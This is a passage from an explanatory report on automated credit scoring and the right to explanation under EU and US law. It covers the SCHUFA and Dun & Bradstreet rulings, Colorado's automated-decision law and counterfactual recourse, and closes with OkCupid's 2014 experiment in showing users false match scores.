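In the second step, the court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, not at how the bank handled it afterwards. On this reasoning, if the bank nearly always follows the score, Article 22 still covers the score even when a bank employee signs the refusal.

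The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could demand an explanation from the bank, which generally does not have the necessary information. She could not demand one from SCHUFA, which has the information, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision.

Under the ruling, this kind of scoring is prohibited unless one of the three exceptions applies. The CJEU did not find that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have had the loan. German law already had a rule on scoring, but the Wiesbaden court doubted that it was an adequate basis for an exception, partly because it regulated only the use of scores, not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

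### When a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The court did not define how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the holding depends on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding about refusals. Another lender may use the same score differently.

Suppose three banks each receive 100 applications from people with low scores:

- Bank A refuses 98 of them because of the score. This is close to the facts of the SCHUFA case, so the score is very probably a decision.
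- Bank B refuses 60, after its staff have also looked at income, savings and job history. The score clearly matters, but it is uncertain whether the bank draws strongly on it.
- Bank C refuses 95, but its own income check would have ruled out 90 of them anyway. The refusal rate is almost as high as at Bank A, although the score changed at most five outcomes.

The example of Bank C shows that a high refusal rate is not enough to prove that a bank relies on the score. A better test would compare applicants with similar finances and different scores, but only the bank has the records for that. An applicant usually sees one refusal and cannot tell whether the bank relies on the score. The agency may not know either, although its duties depend on whether the bank does.

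It is also unclear how much the ruling helps an applicant who wants a person to reconsider their application. If the score counts as the decision, the GDPR's right to human intervention applies to the agency. An agency employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but cannot grant a loan. Bank staff can grant one, but they may never look at the application again if the bank leaves the agency to answer complaints.

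### Dun & Bradstreet Austria and the right to an explanation

The second ruling, the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), is about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. When CK asked how the agency had assessed her, it said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. The information the agency sent her also suggested that her credit standing was very good.

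CK won in an Austrian court in October 2019, but the agency gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, considered the agency's answer sufficient, so she had to sue again. The CJEU did not rule until February 2025.

In the second lawsuit, an expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The CJEU instead held that people have a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because most people could not use it. But an agency can't avoid explaining a calculation by saying that it is too complex.

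The court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. In an invented example, Marta applies for a €2,000 loan, and the lender refuses because her score is 74 out of 100.

| What the agency tells Marta | Does it satisfy the ruling? |
|---|---|
| It weighted her socio-demographic data equally, using a recognised statistical method. | No. She can't tell which data it used or why her score was low. |
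| It sends the full formula, with 40 variables and their coefficients. | No. The answer is complete, but she can't understand it. |
| It used her payment record, the age of her bank account and her recent loan applications. An unpaid bill of €90 lowered the score most, and without it she would have scored 85. | Probably, if this is how the agency calculated the score it sent to the lender. |
| It gives the same explanation, but for a different score from the one the lender received. | No. This is not the procedure actually applied to her application. |

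The third answer gives Marta something to check. If she paid the bill, she can ask the agency to correct its records. She still doesn't know whether 85 would have been enough, because the lender chooses the cut-off. A clear explanation can also leave her with no recourse. If the agency told her that she would have scored 85 with a bank account ten years older, she would understand the refusal but could only wait.

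The court also limited the use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had generally denied access when it would compromise a business secret, and the CJEU held that EU law does not allow this blanket rule.

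Secrecy can still outweigh explanation in an individual case. But the two should conflict less often than agencies have suggested, because a good explanation doesn't have to include the formula. A competitor would learn very little from Marta's third answer about how the agency builds its scores.

### Why consent is a weak basis for scoring

In lending, the consent exception often gives the applicant no real choice, even though it may seem to respect autonomy more than the other exceptions do. Suppose Marta has to tick a box on a bank's online form to agree to an automated decision. If she doesn't, the application ends. She can try another bank, but it may require the same agreement and buy its scores from the same agency.

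A bank could reply that it owes nobody a loan, so it is not threatening to make Marta worse off if she refuses. On a narrow view of voluntariness, her consent might then be valid. But the GDPR requires consent to be freely given, and ticking the box shows mainly that she needs the money and very little about whether she accepts being scored. She also consents before she knows the result or which of her data will affect it.

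Consent would mean more if people could refuse it without serious disadvantage. If Marta could have a loan officer assess her application instead, at the same interest rate and within a few days, ticking the box would show that she preferred the automated assessment.

A lender may prefer to rely on the contract exception, which does not require consent but applies only if the automated decision is "necessary" for the contract. A shop that offers credit at an online checkout can argue that no employee could assess each customer within seconds. The argument is weaker for a large loan repaid over several years, since a bank employee could easily spend an hour assessing it. The exception also suits a credit agency less well than a bank, because the agency is not a party to the loan.

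The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law, would change this part of Article 22. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would largely settle the argument in favour of lenders. People would keep the rights to human intervention, to state their view and to contest the decision, but they would have to rely more on these rights for protection.

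### Germany's scoring law and SCHUFA's new score

Germany chose to rely on the exception for national law. In 2024, after the SCHUFA ruling, the government introduced a bill to replace the old rule with a new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act, according to a document from the Deutscher Bundestag, the federal parliament. The section did not pass until 17 April 2026, when parliament added it to a consumer credit act, according to Noerr's *Act implementing the Consumer Credit Directive 2023 passed* (2026). A paper from the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's parliament, describes the final version as largely the same as the 2024 version.

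Bitkom (2026), the association of Germany's digital industry, objected that the February 2026 draft completely banned the use of address and bank account data, which it argued would endanger established methods of fraud prevention and harm consumers. The ban would prevent people from being scored partly on who their neighbours are, and it would protect account data, which can reveal a great deal about someone's private life. But account data could also help an applicant who has a steady income and almost no credit history.

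SCHUFA believes that section 37a gives scoring a secure legal basis. Its rival CRIF wrote in *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024) that parts of the earlier draft were contrary to EU law. A court may have to resolve this, because the CJEU held in the SCHUFA case that national law can't determine in advance how to balance the interests of agencies and individuals. In September 2025 a court in Lübeck asked the CJEU whether businesses may send customer data to credit agencies in bulk without the customers' consent. If they may not, agencies could lose much of the information they use for scoring, however well they explain the scores.

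In March 2026, SCHUFA introduced a new score that awards points for each of 12 criteria, instead of the roughly 250 it used before. People can see their points and, in principle, check the total. According to Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publisher, SCHUFA says that age, origin, sex and name play no part. The new method also counts all credit enquiries within 28 days as one. Previously, people could lose points for comparing offers from several banks.

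The most useful change may be that consumers and businesses now see the same score. According to the industry association BIIA, before the reform SCHUFA gave consumers a "basic score" that differed from the one it showed businesses. A consumer could therefore check her own score and learn little about the one that had led to a refusal. CK had a similar problem in Austria.

However, most businesses had not switched to the new score by the middle of 2026. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reports that around 25% of the companies that had used its older scores for particular industries had switched, and only eight of the 100 largest users. SCHUFA expected about half of all users to switch by the end of 2026. It has set a transition period until the end of 2028, partly because banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain its approval. Until then,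 an applicant may look up a clear and well-explained score while her bank uses an older one. If the bank refused her because of the older score, an explanation of the new one would not be enough under the Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

The federation of German consumer organisations, vzbv (2026), collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from "very good" or better to "good", "acceptable" or "sufficient" when the scoring method changed, although their finances had not. The complaints show that a person can understand a score and still consider it unfair. People can see from the published points how SCHUFA reached the total, but not why each criterion deserves the points it gets. The complaints don't show how many people lost or gained, or whether the new score predicts repayment less accurately.

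### The Consumer Credit Directive

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), known as the Consumer Credit Directive, gives borrowers rights against the lender itself. Since 20 November 2026, its rules have applied to most consumer loans of up to €100,000, including loans under €200, interest-free credit and "buy now, pay later" offers. Loans secured on a home fall under a separate directive. Deferred payment is exempt if the shop itself offers it, charges no interest and requires full payment within 50 days, or 14 days for large online sellers.

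The text published by the Council of the EU sets out what lenders must do at each stage:

- **Offer.** A lender must tell consumers when it has used automated processing of their data to personalise an offer.
- **Assessment.** It must check income, expenses and other financial circumstances. It may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks, and it may not rely on credit history alone.
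- **Refusal.** It must promptly tell the applicant about the refusal. If it used automated processing, it must say so and explain how to obtain a human assessment and contest the decision. If it refused because of a credit database, it must name the database and the categories of data it considered.
- **Review.** On request, it must explain the assessment clearly, listen to the applicant's view and review both the assessment and the decision.

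The right to a review applies whenever an assessment *involves* automated processing, whereas Article 22 covers only decisions based *solely* on it. An applicant at Bank B, where staff weigh the score against other facts, can therefore ask for a review without proving that the bank draws strongly on the score. She can also make this request directly to the bank, which can lend her the money.

Because of the rule on credit history, a bank that used to follow SCHUFA's score almost automatically now has to consider income and expenses as well. This should improve its decisions, but it may also unintentionally make it harder to show that the bank draws strongly on the score. Some scores could then fall outside Article 22, which would weaken the applicant's rights against SCHUFA but not against the bank.

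A review will not always give the applicant a real chance of a different result. The directive does not specify how long the reviewer must spend or whether they should form an opinion before seeing the score. A bank employee who glances at the same score and confirms the refusal has intervened, but this would not be meaningful human involvement. According to the preamble, a review also need not lead to a loan.

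The law also limits the reviewer's discretion. A lender may grant credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. If Marta brings payslips that the software did not consider, the reviewer can reassess her and approve the loan. But if the new assessment is still negative, the reviewer can't approve the loan out of sympathy, even if Marta understands the risk and wants to take it.

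This limit is partly paternalistic. It is easiest to justify for large loans, where a default can cause lasting harm. A single interest-free purchase of €60 rarely does such harm, although a person can accumulate dozens of them. news.at's *Auch Käufe unter 200 Euro betroffen* warns that a credit check may now stop a purchase at the checkout, and that smaller shops might restrict payment by invoice. Anke Bölinger, a lawyer at CRIF, expects consumers to pay for the extra checks through higher prices.

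Member states had until November 2025 to write the directive into national law, but Germany and Austria missed the deadline. Germany published its act, the *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026), in May 2026. The act includes the duty to tell borrowers about automatically personalised offers and requires lenders to check income and expenses. However, iff (2026), a Hamburg research institute for financial services, notes that the act does not specify exactly which data lenders need. Two lenders could therefore ask the same applicant for very different evidence.

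Austria's lower house passed its new Consumer Credit Act on 21 May 2026, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Bericht des Justizausschusses*. Customers there can now ask a person to review an automated credit decision. CK's case would probably fall outside these rules, because the directive does not treat a service paid for monthly as credit. The rules may apply when a customer also pays for the phone in instalments, according to KOSMO's *Neue Kreditregeln*. A customer refused a contract for the phone service alone would still have to rely on the GDPR.

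## Loan refusals in the United States: reasons, corrections and appeals

An American lender that refuses a loan must give its reasons in an adverse action notice, whether a loan officer or a machine-learning model made the decision. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a 1974 law against discrimination in lending, and from Regulation B, the rules that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues under it. Federal law does not generally require the lender to say that software made the decision, to offer an assessment without it, or to have an employee reconsider the refusal.

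### What a refusal letter must say

A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant the result. If it refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, it is not enough to say that she missed the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards. According to the regulation's official commentary, listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her, and a notice may say "length of residence" without saying how long would have been enough.

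If the lender used a report from a credit agency, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency, as PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes, and to disclose any credit score it relied on. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. But the lender does not have to reopen her application after a correction, so she usually has to apply again.

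### How lenders derive reasons from a score

Suppose a lender uses this formula, with a pass mark of 620:

Score = 640 + 10 × (years of credit history) − 2 × (percent of card limit used) − 30 × (recent missed payments)

Dana has 3 years of credit history, uses 80% of her card limit and has missed no payments. Her score is 640 + 30 − 160 = 510, so the lender refuses her. The formula alone doesn't identify the principal reason. She loses 160 points for card use, but most other applicants lose points for it too.

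Under the official commentary, the lender can choose the reasons by comparing Dana's points for each factor with the average for either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the pass mark. The averages in the table are invented.

| Factor | Dana's points | Average near pass mark | Dana's gap | Average of all applicants | Dana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit history | +30 | +80 | −50 | +120 | −90 |
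| Card use | −160 | −90 | −70 | −80 | −80 |
| Missed payments | 0 | −10 | +10 | −15 | +15 |
| Total score | 510 | 620 | −110 | 665 | −155 |

Dana's main problem is her card use under the first method and her short history under the second. Both answers are accurate, and the lender may choose either method.

In a complex model, the effect of one factor can depend on another. Suppose Dana's card use alone would lower her score by 70 points and her short credit history alone by 50, but together they lower it by 160, because the model treats heavy borrowing by a newcomer as especially risky. Neither factor alone accounts for the additional 40 points. A common solution is to calculate Shapley values, a method from game theory that averages each factor's effect over every order in which the factors could be added. Card use lowers the score by 70 points if it is added first and 110 if it is added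 second, an average of 90. Credit history lowers it by 50 or 90, an average of 70. The two averages add up to the full 160. With hundreds of factors, software usually has to approximate these values, and the result still depends on whom the lender compares Dana with.

In a May 2022 circular on such models, the CFPB took the position that a lender can't excuse a vague notice by saying its model is too complex to explain. A lender that can't identify the specific reasons for a decision therefore can't lawfully use the model for credit decisions. In a September 2023 circular, the CFPB warned lenders against picking the nearest item from the regulation's sample checklist. For example, if a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of the shops she uses, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague as a reason.

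The bureau's current leadership has withdrawn much of its predecessors' guidance, so lenders can't assume that the circulars reflect its enforcement policy. But the circulars only interpret the law. The duty to give specific reasons is in Regulation B itself, and the bureau's major revision of the regulation in April 2026 didn't address that duty.

### From a reason to recourse

If Dana's notice lists "proportion of card limit used", she knows what counted against her but not what to do about it. Cutting her card use to 50% would raise her score to 570, and the lender would refuse her again. She needs to cut it to 25%, which gives 640 + 30 − 50 = 620. Waiting 11 years would also work, since 14 years of history with the same card use gives 640 + 140 − 160 = 620.

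In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed giving people counterfactual explanations. These describe a small change in the facts that would have produced a different result, for example "if you had used 25% of your card limit, we would have approved the loan". The CJEU suggested something similar in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, but Regulation B does not require such explanations.

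To find a counterfactual, a computer searches for a set of facts *x′* that is as close as possible to the applicant's real facts *x* and gives the desired score *y′*. It does so by minimising

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where *f* is the model, *d* is the distance between the two sets of facts, and λ determines how closely the new score must match the target. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each factor by how much that factor typically varies between people. This can have odd results. If card use typically varies by 20 percentage points and credit history by 5 years, Dana's 55-point cut in card use counts as a distance of 2.75 (55 ÷ 20) and the 11-year wait as only 2.2 (11 ÷ 5). The "closest" change is then to wait 11 years.

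Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu (2019) address this problem in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*. Their method considers only changes that a person could make, within realistic limits, and can show when no such change would lead to approval. An applicant with Dana's 3 years of history and two recent missed payments would score only 610 (640 + 30 − 60) even if she paid off her card. She can be told why she was refused, but for now she has no recourse unless the data are wrong. A lender or regulator could use the method to count such applicants before a model is used.

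Even a realistic target can mislead if the factors are linked. Suppose Dana owes $8,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit. She could reduce her credit use to 25% by repaying $5,500, but she may want the loan because she doesn't have $5,500. Opening a second card with a $22,000 limit would also reduce it to 25%. But if the lender measures credit history by the average age of her accounts, the new card would lower that average from 3 years to 1.5, and her score would be 605. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) that such advice requires a causal model, which represents how changing one fact changes the others.

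The lender may also change its rules while the applicant is following the advice. If Dana takes a year to repay the $5,500, she will have 4 years of history and a score of 630. If the lender has meanwhile raised its pass mark to 640, it will still refuse her. A lender could avoid this by promising to honour the target for a fixed period, though it would bear the risk that the old model had underestimated defaults.

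### Massachusetts and the student lender Earnest

In July 2025, Massachusetts Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which makes and refinances student loans. The case was about discrimination and the accuracy of refusal notices.

One of Earnest's refinancing models used the cohort default rate, which measures how often a college's former students default on their loans. According to the attorney general, this led to worse results for Black and Hispanic applicants than for white ones. Earnest also automatically refused applicants who lacked at least a green card, a rule that the state believed risked discrimination by national origin. The attorney general alleged that the company had not tested its models properly for such disparities and had trained them partly on its staff's earlier discretionary decisions. She also alleged that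 some refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons.

Earnest agreed to set up written policies, fair-lending tests and internal controls for its models, and to report to the attorney general on its compliance. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the allegations were true.

A graduate who has never missed a payment cannot change which college she attended or whether her former classmates repay, so even an accurate notice about her college's default rate would give her no recourse. The notice also wouldn't show her that using this rate harmed Black applicants more often than white ones. To find that out, she would need data on many applicants, which a regulator can demand but an individual usually can't.

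### Evidence on access and disparities

Automation can give more people credit. In 2019 the CFPB published results from Upstart, an online lender whose model used education and employment as well as traditional credit data. In Upstart's own comparison, this model approved 27% more applicants than a traditional one, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. Upstart had an interest in a good result, but it reported the figures to its regulator.

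Stronger evidence comes from government-backed emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic. Private lenders chose which businesses to serve but faced no credit risk, so differences in expected repayment can't easily explain their choices. In *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access* (2024), Sabrina Howell and colleagues found that Black-owned businesses got these loans mainly from automated online lenders, especially in areas with more racial hostility. Traditional banks also lent more to Black-owned businesses after automating. However, these findings may not apply to ordinary loans, where lenders have to predict who will repay, using data that may reflect past discrimination.

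Results for mortgages are less encouraging. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech era* (2022), Robert Bartlett and colleagues estimated that Black and Latino borrowers paid over $450 million a year more in interest than other borrowers with the same credit risk. The gap at online lenders was about as large as at other lenders for one large class of mortgages, and smaller for another. In *Predictably Unequal?* (2022), Andreas Fuster and colleagues used mortgage data to compare machine learning with older statistical methods of predicting default, and found that Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from machine learning.

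Both sets of findings can be true at once. Suppose a new model raises approvals from 60 to 75 per 100 applicants in one group and from 40 to 48 in another. Both groups get better access to credit, but the gap between them grows from 20 to 27 approvals per 100 applicants.

Some of the problem comes from the data. Laura Blattner and Scott Nelson found in *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) that credit scores predict default less precisely for groups that lenders have historically served poorly, mainly because their credit records contain less information. They estimated that making scores equally precise across groups would roughly halve the disparity in mortgage approvals. Adding useful data, such as rent payments, might help with this, but replacing the model would do little.

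### The end of disparate-impact liability under Regulation B

Until 2026, Regulation B recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the lender intended. On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a final rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July. The bureau had received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

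The bureau argues mainly from the wording of the statute. According to the National Law Review (2026), ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics, and the CFPB finds nothing in that phrase about effects. In its view, the earlier interpretation relied too much on the law's legislative history. It also fears that liability for effects could push lenders to balance race in their decisions, which might be unconstitutional. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the bureau also argues that the old rule deterred lenders from developing innovative policies.

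The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) argues that the change severely weakens the bureau's enforcement of fair lending. The change particularly affects machine learning, because a model can pick up a factor that correlates with race without anyone intending it. The new commentary still prohibits neutral criteria that serve as proxies for a protected characteristic, but only if someone designed or applied them intending to favour or harm people because of that characteristic. A regulator would struggle to prove such intent against a lender that used college default rates simply because they improved its predictions.

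Other laws limit the effect of the change. Mondaq's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that disparate-impact claims remain available for home loans under the Fair Housing Act. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car finance and personal loans. State laws also still apply. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr, Illinois has enacted its own disparate-impact standard for credit decisions, so lenders there cannot rely on the narrower federal rule. Legal 500's *Consumer Finance Regulatory And Litigation News And Trends* (2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general have reaffirmed their commitment to such protections. The Federal Trade Commission, however, announced in August that it would no longer pursue disparate-impact claims.

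The National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights organisation, is challenging the CFPB's rule in court. Ballard Spahr reports that the alliance now also challenges how the bureau made the rule, and that the case has a lengthy schedule. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA allows disparate-impact claims, and since 2024 courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. A court could therefore reject the bureau's interpretation, or adopt it and make the change much harder for a later administration to reverse. Meanwhile, the bureau has closed every open examination and investigation that relied on disparate impact, according to Legal 500's *CFPB Releases Annual Fair Lending Report For 2025* (2026).

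The Federal Reserve, which supervises many banks, has been more cautious. In November 2026 it warned that rent and employment records used in lending decisions can act as proxies for unfair lending, PYMNTS reports. Such records could also help people with short credit histories. Regular rent payments might help Dana, for instance, while gaps in employment could count against people who had left work to care for children, most of them women. A lender has to compare results across groups to find out which effect is larger, but the change to Regulation B gives it less legal reason to do so.

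An applicant's rights also depend on where the lender got its information. If a reporting company supplied the applicant's rental history, the lender must name that company, and the applicant can dispute errors with the company. If the lender worked out the applicant's rent from bank statements, the applicant may be able to complain only to the lender.

### Colorado's law on automated decisions

Colorado is adding rights that federal law lacks. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, approved by the governor in May 2026, replaces the state's 2024 AI law, which never took effect. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 in lending, education, employment, housing, insurance, health care and essential government services. Health providers and insurers are largely exempt, although health providers must give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies. According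 to the National Law Review (2026), the new law drops the old law's duties concerning algorithmic discrimination. It therefore gives applicants procedural rights but does not replace the protection that the CFPB removed.

The law covers systems that "materially influence" a decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. A score that a loan officer weighs against other facts can therefore count. According to the National Law Review's *Colorado's AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the state's October draft of the implementing rules would presume that a score influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it, unless the company showed otherwise.

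If Dana applied to a Colorado lender in January, the law would give her the following rights:

- **Notice.** The lender must tell her that it uses such a system before the system influences the decision. A prominent public notice near the point of application is enough.
- **Disclosure.** Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language. It must also explain how she can find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.
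- **Correction.** She can ask how to correct factual errors in those data, but she has no right to correction of an opinion, prediction or score.
- **Human review.** She can ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration "to the extent commercially reasonable".

The right to correction would help Dana if her card company had reported an old balance and she really used only 20% of her limit. Her score would then be 630, above the pass mark. If the 80% was accurate but she thought that 510 made her look riskier than she was, she would need the human review instead.

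Under the statute's definition of such a review, the reviewer must have authority to change the decision, be trained for the task, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and understand the system's main factors and limitations. The reviewer must not default to the system's output. A reviewer who looked at Dana's bank statements might discover that her card balance came from one large medical bill. But the definition does not mention time, so a lender could give a qualified reviewer only ten minutes per case.

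The phrase "commercially reasonable" could weaken the right considerably. Colorado's Department of Law adopted its rules on 19 November, and National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they name several relevant factors, including the potential harm to the consumer, the cost and technical feasibility of a review, and the availability of qualified staff. A lender that declines a review must support its decision with specific evidence. Such evidence will be easiest to provide for small loans, where an hour of an employee's time may cost more than the loan would earn.

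Lenders and consumer advocates disagreed about much of this at a hearing in October. Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026) describes a dispute over whether to judge a review by its independence and quality or by whether it changes the outcome. Neither test is enough alone, because a careful reviewer will confirm many correct refusals, but reviewers who confirm every refusal a lender makes in a year are probably deferring to the score.

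Lenders also objected to overlap with the federal notices. Under the statute, a federal adverse action notice is enough if it also contains what Colorado requires. In the August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a lender that refused a personal loan could send the federal notice with added information about the system and the applicant's rights. Under the draft, "credit score and length of employment" were sufficiently specific reasons. Dana would therefore learn more about the system and could ask for a person to review her case, but the lender still would not have to tell her that 25% was the target.

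The law gives her no right to an assessment without the software. California's rules, which also start to apply in January, generally require a business to offer either an opt-out or a human appeal (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). But they apply only where a system replaces human decision-making, so they cover fewer lending decisions.

Dana could not sue under the Colorado law if the lender ignored her request. Only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, the attorney general must generally give a company 60 days to correct a violation before going to court, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The legislature based its first-year funding on adding the equivalent of 0.4 full-time employees. According to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a submission from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce,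 the attorney general plans to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The Chamber instead wanted a binding delay of at least 12 months.

Enforcement may start later than January. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law, and a court order in that case gives it 28 days after the rules are adopted to seek an injunction against the new law. If it does, the attorney general can't enforce the new law until 14 days after the court rules on the request, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026).

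## Match scores on dating sites: the OkCupid experiment

Colorado's law covers loans, jobs and housing but not dating, and dating apps don't notify people when they show others first. Some services also display a match score, their estimate of how compatible two users are. In 2014 OkCupid revealed that it had shown some users false scores to find out whether the score itself drew people together.

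### How a dating service ranks people

Early matching systems relied on what users said they wanted. Liesel Sharabi's *Finding Love on a First Data*, a history of dating algorithms, describes how eHarmony asked people up to 450 questions about themselves and their ideal partner. OkCupid's users answered questions, chose the answers they wanted from a partner and rated how much each question mattered. The match score also depended on how many questions both people had answered. According to an American Mathematical Society blog, OkCupid showed the lowest score that fitted the data, so two users with only two questions in common could not score above 50%.

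People's stated preferences often differ from what attracts them in person, so many services now learn from behaviour. With collaborative filtering, if most people who liked Ana also liked Beth, an app may show Beth to the next person who likes Ana. *Reciprocal Recommender Systems* (2020) describes another system, RECON, which identifies the characteristics shared by the people a user has written to. A man who asks for non-smokers but mostly writes to smokers would see more smokers.

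A dating service also has to consider whether the other person is likely to be interested, which a film site does not. Let *p* be the service's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how much Anna would like Ben, and *q* its estimate of how much Ben would like Anna. RECON combines them with the harmonic mean:

2pq / (p + q)

The table compares this rule with two alternatives, the ordinary average and the product.

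| Pair | *p* | *q* | Average | Harmonic mean | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided interest | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Moderate interest on both sides | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Strong interest and some interest | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The average rates the first two pairs equally, although Ben would probably ignore Anna in the first. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower number, so it puts the moderate pair far ahead. If *p* and *q* are independent probabilities, their product is the chance that both people say yes. The product ranks the third pair above the second, and the harmonic mean reverses that order. Two services with identical data could therefore introduce Anna to different people only because their formulas differ.

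RECON's developers trained it on four weeks of activity by 90,000 users, who had sent 1.4 million messages. According to *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), ranking by mutual interest consistently beat ranking by one side's interest for lists of up to 100 people. The test used past messages, so it did not show how users would respond to the new lists.

### What OkCupid tested

OkCupid knew that pairs with high match scores had longer conversations and more often exchanged contact details. But this might have happened only because users believed the scores. *We Experiment On Human Beings!* (Rudder, 2014), a blog post by one of the site's founders, describes how OkCupid investigated this. The site first told pairs with a true score of 30% that their score was 90%. These users sent more first messages, and more of their exchanges reached four messages, which OkCupid counted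 as a real conversation.

The site then took pairs with true scores of 30%, 60% and 90% and showed each pair one of those three numbers at random. That made nine combinations. Live Science's *Like Facebook, OKCupid Experimented with Users* gives the chance of a four-message conversation for the four most extreme ones:

| | Site showed 30% | Site showed 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True score 30% | 10% | 17% |
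| True score 90% | 16% | 20% |

Showing a match score of 90% instead of 30% raised the chance of a conversation by 7 percentage points for poor matches and 4 for good ones. A true score of 90% instead of 30% raised it by 6 points when the site displayed 30% and by 3 when it displayed 90%. The displayed score therefore mattered at least as much as the true one. Quartz reported a 20% chance of a conversation for compatible couples in general, but that figure applies only to those who saw the correct score. Rudder concluded that the "mere myth of compatibility" works as well as the truth. That conclusion compares the 17% chance for poor matches shown a score of 90% with the 16% chance for good matches shown 30%.

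OkCupid chose the displayed number at random, so any real difference between the columns must come from the number. But the differences may be due to chance. Rudder's post gives no sample sizes, though in an interview for WNYC Studios' *An Imperfect Match* he mentioned "five-hundred or so people who sent messages". If those 500 were spread evenly across all nine combinations, each had about 56 people, and the 7-point gap between 10% and 17% would have a margin of error of about 13 points. OkCupid would have needed about 370 people in each combination to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence is stronger if the 500 people took part only in the first test.

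Rudder also claimed that suggestion caused people "to actually like each other", but an exchange of four messages cannot establish that. One user commented under the post that they had talked for two hours with dates who bored them, hoping that a match score above 90% would prove right. The score had changed this user's behaviour but not their feelings. The experiment did not track relationships, so it also cannot show whether high scores lead to happier couples.

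The sociologist Lisa Wade (2014) found the result interesting because users could read each other's profiles and answers, and so should have noticed a poor match. This resembles automation bias. But writing to a stranger takes little effort, and several of Wade's readers replied that the score had usually worked well for them. Users who give an unlikely match a chance because of a normally reliable score are behaving sensibly, and OkCupid took advantage of their trust.

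### The dispute over consent

OkCupid told the users their correct scores only after the experiment. Its user agreement said it might use personal data for research and analysis, but agreeing to that is different from agreeing to receive false information.

Rudder was unapologetic, arguing that every website experiments on its users and that people act differently once they know what is being studied. He also said that testing upheld users' trust, because if the algorithm had been worse than chance, OkCupid would have been harming everyone without knowing it. When the interviewers asked whether he had considered consulting an ethicist, he joked about paying someone "to wring his hands all day". *Why OKCupid sending users on bad dates was a good idea* (Dalton, 2014) also denied that the site was an exception in experimenting on its users.

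In this experiment, OkCupid showed users numbers that differed from its own best estimate. That is different from comparing two formulas, which a service has to do to improve, because in that case each user sees a number that the company thinks may be right. One commenter who had run psychology experiments made the same distinction, describing this experiment as lying and the other tests in Rudder's post as ordinary product testing.

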